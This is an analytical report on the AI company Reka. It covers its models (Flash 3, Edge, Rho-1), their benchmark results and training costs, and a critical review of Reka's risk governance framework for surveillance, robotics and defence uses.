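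Independent results are less favorable. *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Reka Flash 3*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives Flash 3 a score of 6 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The median for open models of similar size is 8. Flash 3 was a little faster than average, at 89 tokens a second, but it cost $0.80 per million output tokens, compared with a median of $0.30. That is a poor result for a company whose main argument is efficiency, although the comparison probably includes newer models.

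By August 2026, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) was marvelling at Qwen 3.8 27B, another Alibaba model. It scored 52, which is 46 points more than Flash 3, though it was only slightly larger. The gap isn't exact, because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index and the two scores may come from different versions, but it is far too large for those changes alone to explain. Qwen was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, and the best closed models of late 2026 score higher. Flash 3 was 17 months old by August 2026, but it is still the only Reka model on Artificial Analysis's list, and it has no score on version 5.0.2 of the index.

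Reka's current Edge is a different kind of product from the 2024 model of the same name, though both have 7 billion parameters. Reka built this open-weight model to interpret images and video quickly on robots, cars and smart glasses, without a connection to a data centre. It divides a picture into tiles and represents each tile with only 64 tokens, which reduces the arithmetic, so it answers faster and uses less battery power. Reka claims that its average delay is 2.4 times shorter than that of comparable models and that it has "frontier-level visual intelligence". The design makes the claim about speed plausible, but the claim about intelligence needs an outside test, and Artificial Analysis doesn't list the model.

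### Rho-1

Rho-1, the 19B model from October 2026, is Reka's most ambitious project. It handles text, images, video and robot actions in one network that keeps the whole conversation in a single context. Most systems that handle all of these have a central model that passes requests to specialised ones. Reka objects that each transfer takes time and that a specialised model receives only its own small request.

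The network has two parallel streams of layers. The understanding stream handles text and finished pictures, and the generation stream handles the picture or video that the model is making. The two share attention at every layer, so the model can use the whole conversation so far as it generates. It stores that conversation as keys and values, like those in Reka's earlier models, and adds to them with every step.

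When a user asks for a picture, Rho-1 first writes some reasoning and a detailed description of the shot, one token at a time, as a language model does. It then fills the generation stream with random noise. In each pass through the network, it predicts how to get from the noise to a clean picture and removes some of the noise. This normally takes many passes, but Reka used distillation to produce a faster version that needs only eight. A decoder turns the result into pixels, and the picture becomes part of the context, so the user can ask about it or change it later. Rho-1 makes videos the same way. Robot actions are also tokens in this context, so the model can in principle look at a scene, predict what will happen next and choose a movement without using another program.

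In Reka's demonstration, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, turns the drawing into a video shot as if from a drone, and then adds a snowstorm to the video. The user then asks what changed between the two videos. In its private reasoning, Rho-1 wrongly describes the first video as sunny "with falling snow", but its answer correctly puts the snow only in the second. Reka shortened the waiting times and picked the example itself, so the demonstration is better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds.

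Reka acknowledges several weaknesses. The pictures are only 672 by 384 pixels, about an eighth of the pixels in full high definition. Videos drift, so the scene gradually changes when it should stay the same, and edits are brittle. The robot results come from simulation, where robots don't have to deal with slippery cups or worn motors, so success there may not carry over to a real kitchen or factory.

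Reka trained Rho-1 on 320 H100s for 90 days, or 691,200 chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, that is about 10^24 FLOP. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would have cost $1.7 million. Reka's most ambitious model therefore probably took less compute than Core had two and a half years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times Rho-1's compute. Getting text, video and robot control into one working model for under $2 million in chip rent is impressive engineering and the best recent evidence for Yogatama's view that research can make up for a lack of money.

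But Reka has plenty of competition in robotics. Microsoft has a model with the confusingly similar name Rho-alpha, which is based on its Phi models and turns spoken or written commands into control signals for two-handed tasks. General models may be a bigger worry for Reka. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt the painting was very good. This is one demonstration by an OpenAI employee, and painting slowly is easier than catching something that falls. But Astra controlled a real arm, even though OpenAI had presented it as a model for computer work. If general models become good at controlling robots as a side effect of getting better at everything else, a specialist with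 little compute will struggle to stay ahead.

Reka expects more scale and more data to fix Rho-1's problems. It has started on the data with RekaDaily-10k, a collection of over 10,000 hours of egocentric video of household tasks. That is far less than the millions of hours of licensed video used in Flash 3's visual training, but it is closer to what a household robot needs to learn. Scale is harder because of its cost. At the same assumed rent, a training run ten times as large as Rho-1's would cost about $17 million, which Reka can probably afford. A run a hundred times as large would cost $173 million, slightly more than the company's two announced funding totals combined.

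## Who answers for the risks of Reka's models

Reka sells software that monitors security camera footage, and its newest model can produce actions for robots, so its models could hurt people even if they never match the best from OpenAI or Google. Reka (2026) explained how it intends to handle such risks in its *Responsible AI, Model Risk, Ethics & Governance Framework*, dated July 21, 2026. Reka calls the framework a proposed policy and warns that words such as "will" and "must" don't mean that every control already exists. The same warning includes the phrase "when this policy was approved", so it is unclear whether Reka has formally adopted the policy.

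### Tiers, bans and approvals

Reka puts every use into one of four tiers before a model gets access to production data.

| Tier | Typical uses | What Reka requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Anything on the banned list, or too risky even with safeguards | Reka refuses |
| High | Watching public spaces, physical safety, work close to law enforcement, sensitive data | Formal assessment and senior approval |
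| Moderate | Limited uses with modest consequences and human review | An owner's documented approval and suitable tests |
| Low | Internal experiments and minor tasks with non-sensitive data | Basic security, documentation and rules of use |

A model's risk tier depends on its use, so the same 7B model can be low-risk when staff test it on stock photographs and high-risk when it analyzes footage from a station camera.

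Reka says it will not knowingly support face recognition, including watchlists and matching one face against another. It bans customers from using its technology to choose targets or to aim or fire weapons, even if a person approves each shot. Customers also may not use an AI alert as the only basis for an arrest, a fine, the use of force, or a refusal of work, housing, credit or transport. The rule on emotions and intentions is weaker, because Reka promises not to market its models as reliable judges of what someone feels or plans, but a customer could still use such a judgement as one reason among several.

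A high-risk use has to pass seven checks. It needs a legitimate purpose, a review of privacy, security and data rights, and adequate test results for accuracy, fairness and misuse. Operators need training, and the customer has to accept limits on use and cooperate with audits. Working plans must be in place for monitoring the system, responding to incidents and withdrawing it. Someone with authority has to accept the remaining risk. A commercial deadline is not grounds for waiving a check. The file for each deployment should contain 14 items, which is a lot of work for a small company.

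### A camera at a turnstile

One of Reka's examples is an alert for a person crossing a turnstile in a station. This use is high-risk because the camera films a public space and the alert could lead to a fine.

Before any trial, the deployment's owner records the cameras, their hours, who will receive the alerts and what those people may do. The owner also records the harm a wrong alert could cause and any less intrusive alternatives, such as a taller gate. Reka recommends describing an event that a camera can see. For example, "A person crossed over or under the turnstile barrier" is easier to test than "Possible fare evader," which the customer would have to define.

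The system then runs on recorded video or in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its alerts. The trial has to include the crowds, poor light, wheelchairs and varied clothing that the cameras will later film.

Even a good model can produce many false alerts, because most passengers don't climb over barriers. Suppose 50,000 people use the turnstiles in a day and 500 of them climb over. If the model catches 90% of the climbers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will produce 450 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Mistakes are also common on harder tests. On VideoHallucer, which uses trick questions to test whether a model describes things that aren't in a video, Reka Edge scored 59.57 and Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.78, according to the *reka-edge-2603* model card on Hugging Face.

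If the results are good enough, Yogatama or an executive acting for him decides whether to go ahead. Each alert should then show an operator the clip, time, camera and definition of the event. The operator watches the clip and ignores the alert if the evidence doesn't support it. A fine also needs other evidence, and Reka and the customer have to agree in advance on the minimum evidence required. The framework bans automated bulk enforcement.

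Watching the video can confirm that someone climbed over the gate, but not that they hadn't paid, because the gate might have jammed. Mistakes about fares can have serious consequences even without AI. Nessen (2026) described in *MTA will test body-worn cameras on bus fare enforcement teams* how New York inspectors had wrestled a school dean, Kyle Taylor, to the ground over a $3 bus fare. Taylor, whose arm was in a sling a week later, said he had paid with a paper transfer.

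### One accountable person

Under the framework, a product or deployment owner prepares the record, coordinates the tests and fixes problems. Staff with relevant expertise give advice, and Reka may hire outside specialists. Yogatama is accountable for all of the company's AI governance. He decides whether high-risk uses go ahead, or delegates that decision. Staff must report serious incidents and unresolved high risks to him, and these go to the board only "where appropriate".

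This arrangement makes sense for a small company. Yogatama understands the technology and has the authority to turn down a contract. A safety committee at Reka would probably consist of people who already report to him, and each might assume that somebody else had checked the risky part.

But Yogatama also has to bring in revenue and satisfy investors. A large security contract could help pay for the next training run, and he would decide whether it was too dangerous to accept. Reka partly addresses this conflict by saying that whoever accepts a high remaining risk should not be "solely the commercial owner of the deployment". This rule would stop a sales manager from approving their own deal, but not Yogatama, because a chief executive always has duties besides commercial ones.

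The board could act as a check, but the framework doesn't define when it should be involved, so presumably Yogatama decides. Radical Ventures took a board seat in 2022, and investors want sales as well. Employees can raise concerns with Yogatama or a designated executive, and Reka promises not to retaliate. Someone worried about a decision Yogatama made has no obvious way to raise it. Requiring board approval for the riskiest uses would help with both problems.

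### What Reka already sells for surveillance

Reka's sales material advertises some uses that its framework discourages. On its page for security customers, Reka offers to detect "suspicious activities", while the framework lists "suspicious activity" as an example of a prompt that needs caution. In a blog post written with Reka, Oracle says the product understands intent and tracks people across time and locations. Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, has a page titled *AI Solutions for Public Safety, Efficiency & Multilingual Communication* that also advertises tracking people from camera to camera. Under the framework, following a man by his red jacket might be acceptable after a review, but following him by his face would not. Reka's security page predates the framework, and the company ought to update its advertising to match.

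Police already use the product. Reka (2025) described how officers in Ohio could track suspects across city blocks and search for a car by its number plate. The framework's identity rules cover faces and other biometric signals but not number plates, although a plate can usually be traced to a named owner. Reka and Oracle both report a 42% reduction in crime in Orange Village, Ohio, without giving the number of crimes or the period. Oracle puts the police's cost savings at 40%, while Reka puts them at 65%.

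Reka's security page includes a demonstration in which its model correctly describes a house on fire, but the label below reads "Possible break-in". Whoever made the page probably made a copying mistake, but an operator using the system would have to notice an error like that.

Human review works better for false alerts than for missed events. Reka says its models power Guardian AI, a surveillance product from its partner Turing that handles over 10 million events a day at more than 13,000 sites, or about 770 per site. Spending 30 seconds on each of one site's daily events would take a person more than six hours, so people will mostly look at what the software selects. The framework provides for separate studies of missed events, which are important at this scale.

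### Where Reka's control ends

Reka admits that it can't technically prevent every banned use. It doesn't promise to inspect customers' prompts, and if a customer runs a model on its own servers, Reka may never see the prompts, answers or logs. For individuals using its online service, Reka's *Terms of Use* (2025) let the company monitor content but don't require it to.

Many customers want this privacy. A film studio may choose Reka because an unreleased film never has to leave the studio's computers. But Reka also can't see misuse on a customer's private servers. It can check customers before a sale, write restrictions into contracts, and withdraw support or end the licence if it learns of a violation.

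Reka's standard contract, the *Business Terms* (2024), makes the customer "solely responsible" for its prompts, the model's output and any use of that output. The clause on responsible use forbids discriminatory, unethical and illegal content but doesn't mention face recognition or weapons. Reka may ban these uses in individual contracts, since high-risk customers have to accept further restrictions. The framework expects the organisation using the system to handle complaints from the public, so a passenger wrongly accused of jumping a turnstile would probably have to complain to the transit company first. Yogatama is accountable mainly within Reka.

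Reka has even less control over weights that people have downloaded. It labels Edge "Open Source", but the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, allows commercial use only by those with less than $1 million in yearly revenue. Open-source licences don't normally exclude larger businesses. The limit might help Reka act against a big company, but it seems unlikely to apply to a police force or an army, and it doesn't let Reka delete anyone's copy. Another user uploaded the copy of Edge that carries this model card, and a compressed version of the model can run on a phone.

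The older Flash 3.1 has an even less restrictive licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Reka Flash* lists it as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose, including commercially.

### "Autonomous defense"

When Reka announced its merger with Moonvalley in June 2026, it listed "autonomous defense" first among the uses of its models. The framework published the following month bans aiming or firing any weapon, whatever the target, so "autonomous defense" can't include a system that shoots down drones or missiles by itself.

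Several other military uses could satisfy both documents. A robot could patrol a base and alert guards to a hole in the fence. A driverless truck could deliver supplies, or a drone could look for wounded soldiers. Reka explicitly allows narrow uses that protect life, such as detecting smoke or an abandoned hazardous object, as long as they go through a separate review first and nobody uses the system to target people.

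Reconnaissance is harder to classify. On its defence page, Reka offers to find "entities of interest" in intelligence and surveillance footage. The same software could help a rescue team find a vehicle full of refugees or help an artillery crew find a vehicle to hit. Supplying the artillery crew would break the ban, even if an officer made the final decision. Reka might not know how a customer was using the software, because it also offers models that run with no outside connection and that customers can train further on classified data. To audit such a system properly, Reka would need staff with security clearance.

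Reka's standard contract doesn't license its software for "time-critical or mission-critical functions", yet on its defence page the company offers models built for "mission-critical visual intelligence". Military customers would presumably negotiate their own contracts.

A search found no defence customers named by Reka or its partners. The only customer on Reka's defence page is Shutterstock. Reka belongs to the Oracle Defense Ecosystem, a programme that helps companies offer their products to defence buyers. According to SalesTechStar's *Reka and Carahsoft Partner to Deliver Custom AI Models for Government Agencies*, Carahsoft also makes Reka's products available through several federal and state purchasing contracts. These arrangements make it easier for military buyers to choose Reka, but they don't prove that any have done so.

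### Severe risks and the state laws

The framework mostly covers harm from particular deployments, such as unfair treatment, loss of privacy and false alerts. Safety frameworks at the largest AI companies usually name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. Reka promises to assess new capabilities for misuse before release but sets no such thresholds. This is understandable for a company whose models trail the best ones, though Reka should test for these abilities before releasing weights it can't take back.

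A more immediate gap is that the framework has a detailed standard for security cameras but none for robots. It generally requires a trained person to review an alert before anyone takes serious action, but a robot carrying a kettle can't wait for approval of each movement. Rho-1 came out three months after the framework, so the framework already needs updating.

State laws on frontier AI don't fill these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the estimate for Rho-1. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Reka had no revenue when it raised money in 2023, Hu reported in *AI model startup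 Reka raises $50 million led by DST Global*. The company doesn't publish current figures, but half a billion dollars would be very surprising for a business that investors valued at just over $1 billion in 2025. Neither law is therefore likely to require Reka to publish a safety framework, though ordinary laws on privacy and discrimination still apply.

Reka's leaders seem to have said little about severe risks. A web search found nothing from Yogatama on dangers such as AI escaping human control, though it didn't cover the other founders. He told Cerebral Valley that his main goal was for AI to benefit as many people as possible, and that he wanted AI workers to free employees for critical decisions and oversight. In a statement about the Carahsoft deal, which McMiler quoted on the government contracting site ExecutiveBiz, he promised AI that "serves the public good".

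Malinowski, who joined in the merger, came closest to a technical argument about safety when he said that robots able to simulate consequences would make AI "much safer" and more responsible. Simulating consequences could well prevent accidents, such as a robot knocking over a pan of hot oil. But it wouldn't stop someone from giving the robot a harmful order, and better planning might help the robot carry it out.
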